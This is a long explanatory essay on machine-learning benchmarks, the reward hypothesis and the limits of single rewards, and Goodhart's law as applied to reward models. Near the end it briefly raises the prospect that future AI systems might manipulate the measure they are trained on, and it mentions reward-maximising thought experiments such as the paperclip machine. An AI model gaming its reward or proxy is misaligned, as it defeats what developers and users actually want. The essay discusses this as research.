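Papers from this period often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose method A reaches 80 per cent accuracy with 1,000 examples and 88 per cent with a million, while method B reaches 60 and 95 per cent. A learning curve shows that A is the better choice for a hospital with 1,000 patient records. A table that gives only the results at a million examples ranks B first. Koch and Peterson report that such tables largely replaced learning curves.

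### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted her dataset, ImageNet, to cover the visual world. She took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and crowd workers helped match images to them, according to Princeton Engineering. In the annual ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs had to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. The contest therefore measured vision by whether a program chose the right noun, and gave no credit for working out what was happening in the picture.

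*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how the contest changed the field. Nobody entered a deep learning program (a neural network with many layers) in 2010 or 2011, when the lowest error rate was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

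Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. But AlexNet was much larger, with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, while LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet's creators could train a network of that size because they used graphics chips, which were originally made for video games and perform many calculations at once.

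Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had much less effect than the ImageNet result, so a contest win alone does not explain why the field changed direction. Dotan and Milli point to ImageNet's size. The 2010 edition had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, whereas PASCAL VOC, a better-established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year. Deep learning does especially well with large amounts of data and computing power. When researchers treated the ImageNet result as proof that deep learning was better, they also accepted that methods should be compared under those conditions.

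Dotan and Milli argue that this choice involves political values, because expensive computing favours rich companies, large datasets can threaten privacy, and long training runs use a lot of energy. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how much any of these values influenced researchers. AlexNet made fewer errors on those images regardless of anyone's values. But concluding from that result that deep learning is the better method in general requires a value judgment, and a person who cares about privacy or has little data may reasonably disagree.

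### Fewer methods and fewer datasets

Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, for keywords associated with five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed about the same, so their share fell. They call the result a monoculture and blame it partly on benchmarking. A researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest making a small change to the method that already holds the record.

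The keyword counts fit this explanation, but they would look the same if researchers had switched because deep learning solved their problems better. The interviews provide some support for Koch and Peterson's view. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

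Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied the datasets themselves. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the data they use, and examined 26,691 papers on 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income. With n datasets, of which dataset i has xᵢ uses and the average has x̄, it is

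G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄),

which they multiplied by n ÷ (n − 1) to correct for small numbers. A result of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, with seven uses of the first and one use of each of the others. The differences add up to 36, so G is 36 ÷ 80, or 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60.

That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In half of the communities that worked on a task, at least 57.8 per cent of dataset use involved data made for a different task. Only 7.49 per cent of papers on image generation tested their programs on datasets made for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use across the catalogue.

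Some concentration on a few datasets is useful, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same data, and few institutions can afford to label a million images. But a small group of dataset makers then decides, in effect, what counts as recognising a face or producing a good picture.

### What highly cited papers claimed as strengths

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers presented as good about their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand, each with the qualities it praised. Performance was praised in 96 per cent of the papers, the ability to generalise to other data in 89 per cent, and efficiency in 84 per cent, but 68 per cent did not mention any need in society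 that the work might meet, and 98 per cent did not mention possible harm.

Birhane and colleagues found that papers that valued efficiency usually presented it as a way to train larger models, and only 15 per cent of them praised a method for needing few resources. They also question the habit of averaging over all test examples. A program that is right for 99 per cent of a majority group and 60 per cent of a minority group still scores about 97 per cent if the minority makes up a twentieth of the test.

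Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values each paper expressed, though they agreed well on which values were most common. The sample shows what influential authors emphasised in short technical papers, and those authors may have cared about harms they did not mention. The sample also combines papers from before and after 2012, so the 96 per cent figure cannot show that the ImageNet contest made researchers care more about performance.

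### How a scoring rule can create a sudden jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This suggested that a slightly larger model might suddenly acquire a new skill, possibly a dangerous one.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model's expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

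| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Suppose the four rows are four successively larger models. With partial credit, the smallest model is already half right and the others improve on it steadily. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the smallest would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, the next would look weak, and the largest would seem to have gained an ability that the smallest lacked.

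Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps became gradual improvements. By choosing a harsh enough metric, they also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where none had been reported. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

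The all-or-nothing score can be the right one. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so someone who wants a program to copy telephone numbers should care about perfect answers. For that user the jump is real, but it does not show that anything inside the model changed suddenly. A developer who tracks the model's chance of getting each token right may see the improvement coming.

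Later work suggests that the metric explains only some of the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same data and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even on metrics without an all-or-nothing threshold. In a follow-up that year, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it assigns to the particular wrong options as well as the right one, and that these are hard to predict from the model's size.

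### Why benchmarks worked

Judging methods by a shared test score narrowed research, but it also let unfashionable methods win. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that most machine-learning researchers had considered deep networks impractical to compute and lacking in theoretical elegance. A committee that shared this view might well have turned AlexNet's creators down, but it could not easily dismiss a lead of ten percentage points on images the creators had not seen. Hidden Markov models had benefited in the same way in 1988. Shared datasets also spared small laboratories the cost of collecting their own, and let other teams check a claim by running the program themselves.

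Statisticians had good reason to expect the procedure to fail. A test set gives a fair estimate of a program's accuracy only if nobody has used it to choose that program, but researchers put their test sets online and constantly tested programs on them. If 1,000 people flip coins to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably get about 66 right. Years of competition on the same images could similarly have selected programs that were merely lucky.

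In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether ImageNet results hold on new images, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs ranked in largely the same order. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a more demanding test. Researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet programs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

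This is strong evidence that the programs had improved at classifying images in general, not just at one test. It supports the ranking much more than the scores, so a buyer could reasonably choose the top program but should not expect it to achieve the advertised accuracy. Because all these tests rank programs by accuracy, they cannot show whether a ranking by another quality, such as how much data a program needs, would have been more useful.

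Rankings are less stable when they combine many tasks, as most tests of language models now do. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Two weak models are then added, and they finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Other problems with testing language models include whether they saw the test questions in training and whether the questions measure the abilities they are meant to measure.

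### The score, the money and the chips

The history lets us roughly separate the effect of the definition from that of hardware. Researchers compared programs by accuracy throughout the 1990s and 2000s, yet several families of methods flourished. The field narrowed only after graphics chips and large datasets became available, so the accuracy score alone cannot have caused the narrowing. The chips were not enough either. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, but most researchers changed direction only after a network won a prominent contest by a wide margin.

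Methods could narrow without everyone using the same few datasets. Deep learning took over language research too, but Koch and colleagues found that researchers in that field created more of their own datasets than other researchers and borrowed less. Concentration on a few datasets also rose more slowly among them, if at all.

Money reinforced the change. Among the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues examined, the share with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Companies with vast amounts of data had good reason to invest in methods that improve with more data. They also wanted better search results and more targeted advertising, and would probably have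 paid for deep learning even if no conference had published a ranking.

Developments in other sciences support the same conclusion. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than research as a whole in all four of the broad domains it examined. Work using logistic and linear regression, which scientists often use to estimate how one factor relates to another, stagnated or grew more slowly than research overall. Public accuracy rankings determine what gets published in few of these sciences, so the tools must have spread partly because they are useful. Koch and Peterson suspect that the standards of machine learning spread with the tools, because scientists who cannot explain how a network reaches its answers have to judge it by its predictions.

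Defining progress as a higher score on a shared test best explains why researchers stopped asking for other things, such as a ranking of programs by accuracy per training example or an explanation of why a method works. Faster chips did not prevent them from asking for either. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NeurIPS for work published ten years earlier. In their speech, they recalled how strictly colleagues had once demanded mathematical guarantees, and compared deep learning to alchemy because its users understood so little of why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting methods that work because nobody has a theory of them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Another benchmark could not have settled the argument, because both sides accepted that deep networks scored higher but disagreed about whether progress also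 required understanding them.

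## What can and cannot be expressed as a single reward

Researchers use benchmark scores to compare finished programs and rewards to train new ones. To train a household robot, a designer has to put a number on everything that matters in a house. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". The designer may choose the wrong numbers, and some goals cannot be expressed by any choice of numbers.

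### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose, we can think of it as maximising the expected total of one number that an agent receives over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. In its usual form, an agent that follows policy π from a starting state s₀ has the value

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

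Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and R is the reward for taking that action in that state. E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One route takes two steps but loses the parcel half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41. Another route takes ten steps and always delivers, so its value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The robot will prefer the faster route. If γ is 0.99, the values become 0.49 and 0.90, and the robot prefers the reliable route. By choosing γ, the designer also decides how much risk the robot should accept for speed.

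The reward in this formula depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and it is the standard kind in reinforcement learning.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. McGill University's course slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, describe the traditional approach as giving each ability its own goal, such as object recognition for perception. On the new view, one simple goal could produce all the abilities if the environment is rich enough. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have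 to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or even build a company.

Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while Silver and colleagues' claim is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Sutton's hypothesis matters so much to AI researchers. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and every goal can be expressed as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

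### Two good policies that no reward can single out

Imagine a robot that shuttles between two corridors, starting in the first. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right. People in the building don't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both. The designer therefore wants "always left" and "always right" to be the only optimal policies.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and keeping right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The robot is in the first corridor at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so rewards there have a total weight of A = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …. Rewards in the second corridor have a total weight of B = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ….

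| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always left | A·L₁ + B·L₂ |
| Always right | A·R₁ + B·R₂ |
| Left in the first corridor, right in the second | A·L₁ + B·R₂ |
| Right in the first corridor, left in the second | A·R₁ + B·L₂ |

The values of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed policies. Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, with value V. The values of the mixed policies then add up to 2V, and since neither can exceed V, both must equal V. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too.

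Abel and colleagues proved this for a task in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. That is the same problem with the action names swapped in one state. They add that changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from one state to another doesn't help. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that may walk in any direction as long as it never turns.

A designer could set a weaker requirement, that every acceptable policy be worth more than every unacceptable one. A single reward can meet it when only "always right" is unacceptable, since a lower reward for keeping right in each corridor would put that policy last. It cannot do so when the two mixed policies are unacceptable and the other two are acceptable, because the two pairs have the same total value, so both policies in one pair cannot be worth more than both in the other.

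Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that either constructs a suitable reward or proves that none exists. For each relevant policy, the method computes how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the standard method of linear programming can solve all the inequalities together.

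They applied this procedure to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. The two-state case is therefore not an isolated exception. But people do not choose their goals at random, so we cannot infer from this experiment how often designers will run into the problem.

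The corridor problem disappears if the robot's state includes the side it used last. The designer can then set the reward to 1 when the robot stays on the same side and 0 when it switches. This reward is still a single number, so the impossibility arises because the original reward could not depend on what the robot did earlier.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies, and suppose that a goal is a set of preferences among histories (records of what happened and what the agent did) and among gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show when a person's choices amount to maximising the average of a single number.

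Completeness requires that any two outcomes can be compared, so that either one is preferred or they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible exception. A judge may prefer neither a just sentence nor a merciful one without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, the judge would prefer whichever one was slightly improved.

Transitivity means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C. Suppose three owners tell a robot to do whatever most of them want. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences violate transitivity.

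Independence requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Limits on averages can break this rule. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to deliver as many parcels as possible, but to scuff the walls no more than twice a day on average. A careful routine delivers 10 parcels a day with one scuff, and a fast one delivers 20 with three. The engineer prefers the careful routine because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works at all. The careful routine then averages 5 parcels and 0.5 scuffs a day, and the fast one averages 10 parcels and 1.5 scuffs. Both now stay within the limit, so the engineer prefers the fast routine.

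Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who puts safety absolutely first breaks this condition. If A is two deliveries, B is one delivery, and C is a fatal accident, then any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and no chance of C makes it better, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Few people live by such a rule, since most people accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a shop.

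The condition on time concerns what happens when we put the same step in front of two possible futures. This may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must not reverse their order. In symbols, the value u of a step t followed by a future h must be

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount factor γ(t) may vary from step to step. The corridor goal breaks this condition, because after keeping left the robot should keep left, and after keeping right it should keep right. The same two futures change places depending on what came before.

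A preference for steady results can also violate the condition on time. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, each equally likely, and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the number it received, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, but the agent can follow that policy only if it remembers the first number.

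Without the condition on time, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still guarantee a single number for each complete history. A designer could reward each step by how much it adds to the value of the history so far. But that might require remembering the whole history, and an agent with two actions can produce more than a million different sequences in 20 steps. With enough memory, a reward can express the goal of keeping to one side, but not the engineer's limit on average scuffs, because that limit violates independence.

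Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. A defender of the hypothesis can also argue that some of the excluded goals are defective. The robot with three owners, for example, would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B, ending up with B again and less money. This defence is weaker for limits on averages, which engineers have good reasons to set.

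### Several rewards with minimum totals

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) considers an agent that receives several rewards at once. A policy is acceptable if the total of each reward reaches a set minimum. Miura solves the two-state problem with two rewards and a γ of 0.9. Applied to the corridors, this solution gives the robot rewards of 1 and −1 for keeping right in the first corridor or left in the second, and two zeros otherwise. The first reward must total at least 2, and the second at least −8.

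| Policy | First total | Second total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Always right | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Left in the first corridor, right in the second | 0 | 0 | No |
| Right in the first corridor, left in the second | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proved that multiple rewards can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, which take the same action whenever they are in the same state, as long as no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. The number of rewards needed never exceeds the number of unacceptable policies. That limit can be large, since with ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies.

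In the corridor example, the second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The designer succeeds by requiring a total between 2 and 8 instead of the largest possible total. But no number of extra rewards can exclude a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor, unless one of them depends on the side the robot used last. Although this robot switches sides about half the time, its totals are 5 and −5, halfway between those of the two consistent policies, so it meets any minimum that both of them meet.

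### Why a weighted sum never picks the balanced outcome

Suppose a manager can send 10 units of water to one village, 10 to another, or split the supply. Splitting wastes some water, so each village gets 4. The possible outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

The obvious way to combine two numbers into one is a weighted sum. If the first village has weight w and the second 1 − w, supplying only the first scores 10w, supplying only the second scores 10(1 − w), and splitting the water scores 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so one of the unbalanced outcomes always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights makes the manager split the water. If splitting wasted less and gave each village 6 units, equal weights would favour it by 6 to 5.

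The manager could instead score each outcome by the smaller of the two amounts. The scores are then 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced outcome ranks highest. This score is also a single number, so the example is evidence against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general.

Suppose the manager can also toss a coin and send all the water to the winner. Each village then gets 5 units on average, which is more than 4, but one village always gets nothing, so the smaller amount is always 0. A manager who maximises the average of the smaller amount therefore still splits the water, as a reward-maximising agent would. If the manager instead maximises the smaller of the two averages, he or she tosses the coin. No single reward can represent this second goal, because sending everything to either village scores 0 while tossing a coin between them scores 5, which violates independence.

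If the water arrives day by day, rewarding the agent for the smaller village's amount also requires memory. Suppose the first village gets 10 units on Monday and the second gets 10 on Tuesday. The smaller amount is 0 on each day, but the smaller total over both days is 10. The right reward for each day is the rise in the smaller running total, which is 0 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. The agent's state must therefore include how much each village has received so far.

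### Vamplew and colleagues against "reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums cannot reach some of the best compromises. The water example shows that they were right, but not that an agent needs several rewards, since the smaller amount is itself a single number. Their better example was goals that put one objective absolutely before another. No single reward can represent such goals when risk is involved, because they violate continuity.

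Their practical arguments for keeping the objectives separate are more persuasive, and they hold even when one number could express the final choice. An agent that records only the smaller amount cannot tell (10, 0) from (0, 10), because both score 0. If the first village's well runs dry and that village needs priority, an agent that has recorded both amounts already has the information it needs to respond. Separate records also let people check which compromise an agent made and change it, without guessing the right weights in advance.

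Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that the brain has no plausible candidate for a single reward signal. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value the brain gives to food rises with hunger. Dopamine, the most familiar candidate, signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But a reward can depend on an animal's state, including its hunger, so a single reward can still be larger for food when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective, reproductive success, and that it produced animals with many drives. This gives Silver and colleagues some support, although evolution took a very long time.

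In discussing safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Keeping several objectives may help designers notice what they have left out, but it does not guarantee safety, because an agent can also exploit a badly chosen way of combining them.

The theorems on what a reward can express don't refute the claim that reward is enough. The claim is about what an agent would learn while pursuing a reward, and the reward itself can be easy to write down, such as one for collecting pebbles. Testing the claim is the harder problem. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues offered repeated assertions instead of specific evidence. If an agent failed to develop language,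 a defender could always say that its environment was too simple to require language. The McGill slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better slogan, which still emphasizes a rich environment but doesn't commit to a single number.

### What a single reward made possible

The condition on time excludes some goals, but it also makes learning practical. It lets an agent split the value of a state into the reward it gets now and the value of what comes next:

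value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (reward now + γ × value of the next state).

This is the Bellman equation for the simple case in which each action has only one possible result. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for entering the room with its charger, and γ is 0.9. The room next door is worth 1, the room before that 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The robot can calculate these values by working backwards from the charger, without comparing every possible route.

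A robot that doesn't know the building can learn these values by trial and error. One algorithm for this, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot values a move at 0.5, receives no reward for it, and arrives in a room where its best estimate is 1. The target is 0.9, so if the estimate moves halfway there, it becomes 0.7. If the reward depended on the whole history, the state would have to include that history, so the robot would hardly ever be in the same state twice and could seldom reuse what it had learned.

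*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) credits the reward hypothesis with starting a research programme that led to many of the field's most celebrated results. Researchers had found the idea productive long before Sutton stated it in 2004. Richard Bellman published his method in 1957, Q-learning was established by 1992, and a reinforcement-learning program was playing backgammon by 1995.

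### What researchers studied and what they neglected

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that the same framework narrowed the field. Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. They have developed many variants of this model of the environment but have no equally standard model of an agent. Q-learning is one way an agent might learn rather than a general account of what an agent is. As a result, researchers have little common language for studying where an agent ends and its environment begins, or how limited computing power affects the agent.

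The framework also encouraged researchers to treat learning as a search that ends. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, so an agent can in principle find it and stop learning. This suits Go or an Atari game, but not a household robot whose surroundings and owners' wishes keep changing. Abel and colleagues want more research on continual learning, in which an agent keeps adapting and may never settle on a solution. They accept that researchers will keep using rewards, but ask them to remember which goals the five conditions exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals.

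Their case rests on their knowledge of the field. They did not measure how much work went into each topic, whereas Koch and Peterson counted papers on different methods. They also cite research on continual learning that uses rewards, and a standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which explains that an agent always tries to get more reward but need not reach the maximum. The reward hypothesis alone therefore does not imply stopping at a solution.

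Convenience is at least as good an explanation for the interest in tasks that an agent can finish. Miura points out that games come with a reward, the score, while in many other problems a designer has to invent one. A game also ends, and everyone can see who won. Researchers committed to the hypothesis also looked for its limits. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the proof, published the same year, that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

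### Where rewards come from

In the 2026 version of *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon use biology to support this critique. They argue that evolution violates the completeness condition. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and neither is better. Evolution keeps whatever is good enough to reproduce, and new species often escape competition by finding a new way to live. Hamidi and Deacon compare this to novelty search, in which a program looks for behaviour unlike any it has tried before instead of trying to raise a score.

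This is a good description of evolution, but it's weak evidence against the reward hypothesis. Completeness is a condition on the preferences of someone who has a goal. Evolution has no preferences, as Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge when they say it cannot be an agent. An individual grasshopper might still be able to rank everything that could happen to it, even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

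Their argument about individual animals is stronger. Body temperature and salt levels have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximise them. A goal of gathering food while keeping the average risk of death below some level breaks independence in the same way as the engineer's limit on scuffs. The best policy may be to forage half the time, chosen at random, whereas a single reward always allows an optimal policy with no randomness. Whether animals have goals of this form remains to be shown. An animal that finds food less attractive as danger increases could be maximising a single reward that depends on its state.

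Hamidi and Deacon also ask how an agent comes to have a reward. In AI, the engineer supplies it or trains a program to infer it from people's judgments. In animals, rewards may come from the need to keep the body within safe limits that evolution set. But evolution can begin only once something maintains and copies itself, so Hamidi and Deacon look for the origin of goals in the chemistry of the first living things. They admit that they haven't shown how such a process could work in a brain. A researcher who takes the reward as given can study how an agent pursues its goal without asking why it has that goal.

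## What happens when the measure becomes the training target

Even when a single number could express a developer's goal, the developer rarely has that number, so they train the system on a proxy. A system that keeps improving on the proxy may stop improving at what the developer cares about. Economists and social scientists described this problem in government statistics long before language models existed.

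### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to their incomes and to interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its limits on bank lending, since it could apparently control the money supply through interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation no longer held for the broader measure of money. Goodhart thought this was largely because banks were now free to compete for deposits by offering better rates.

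In 1975 Charles Goodhart joked at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that people have since interpreted the law much more widely. In the popular version, any measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. There was some evidence for Goodhart's original claim. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the measure of money policymakers targeted behaved differently from the measures they didn't target.

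In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended themselves with an operational definition, saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of learning, but only while teachers aimed at general competence.

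### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind these failures. The simplest, which they call regressional, is that choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves with a mean of zero and equal variance. The expected quality of an answer is then

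score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise),

which is half its score. An answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, so harder selection widens the gap between score and quality from 1 to 2.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, says this failure seems the easiest to beat because we can discount high scores for luck. Discounting corrects our expectations, but if every score is equally noisy, the same option still ranks first. The failure is also mild. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that under these assumptions expected quality always rises with the score, so selecting harder never lowers it.

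Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose quality follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a marking program scores each answer at its true quality but adds 10 points to one in 1,000, chosen at random. Among answers that score above 2, about 96 per cent deserve their score, and the average quality is 2.3. Among answers that score above 4, about 97 per cent are marking errors, and the average quality is 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how common extreme errors are. When they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can do harm.

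Extremal failure happens when a relation that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. For example, wind speed increases with height near the ground, but the relation changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Gao and colleagues give an example involving answer length. If the longer answers are better among the ones people have judged, a program may learn that longer is always better, and training on its scores will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This failure is harder to anticipate because the measure may work well until the system reaches cases that nobody has examined.

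In causal failure, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. For example, altering pupils' marks does not help them learn. Training general test-taking skills may raise the scores on two tests, but each score will then predict the other less well than before.

Adversarial failure occurs when someone else, with different aims, manipulates the measure. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. The Texarkana contractors are another example. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a measure, but that later systems might be able to.

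### Learning a reward from people's choices

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They show raters a question with two answers, ask which is better, and train the model on thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use that number as the reward for training a second language model.

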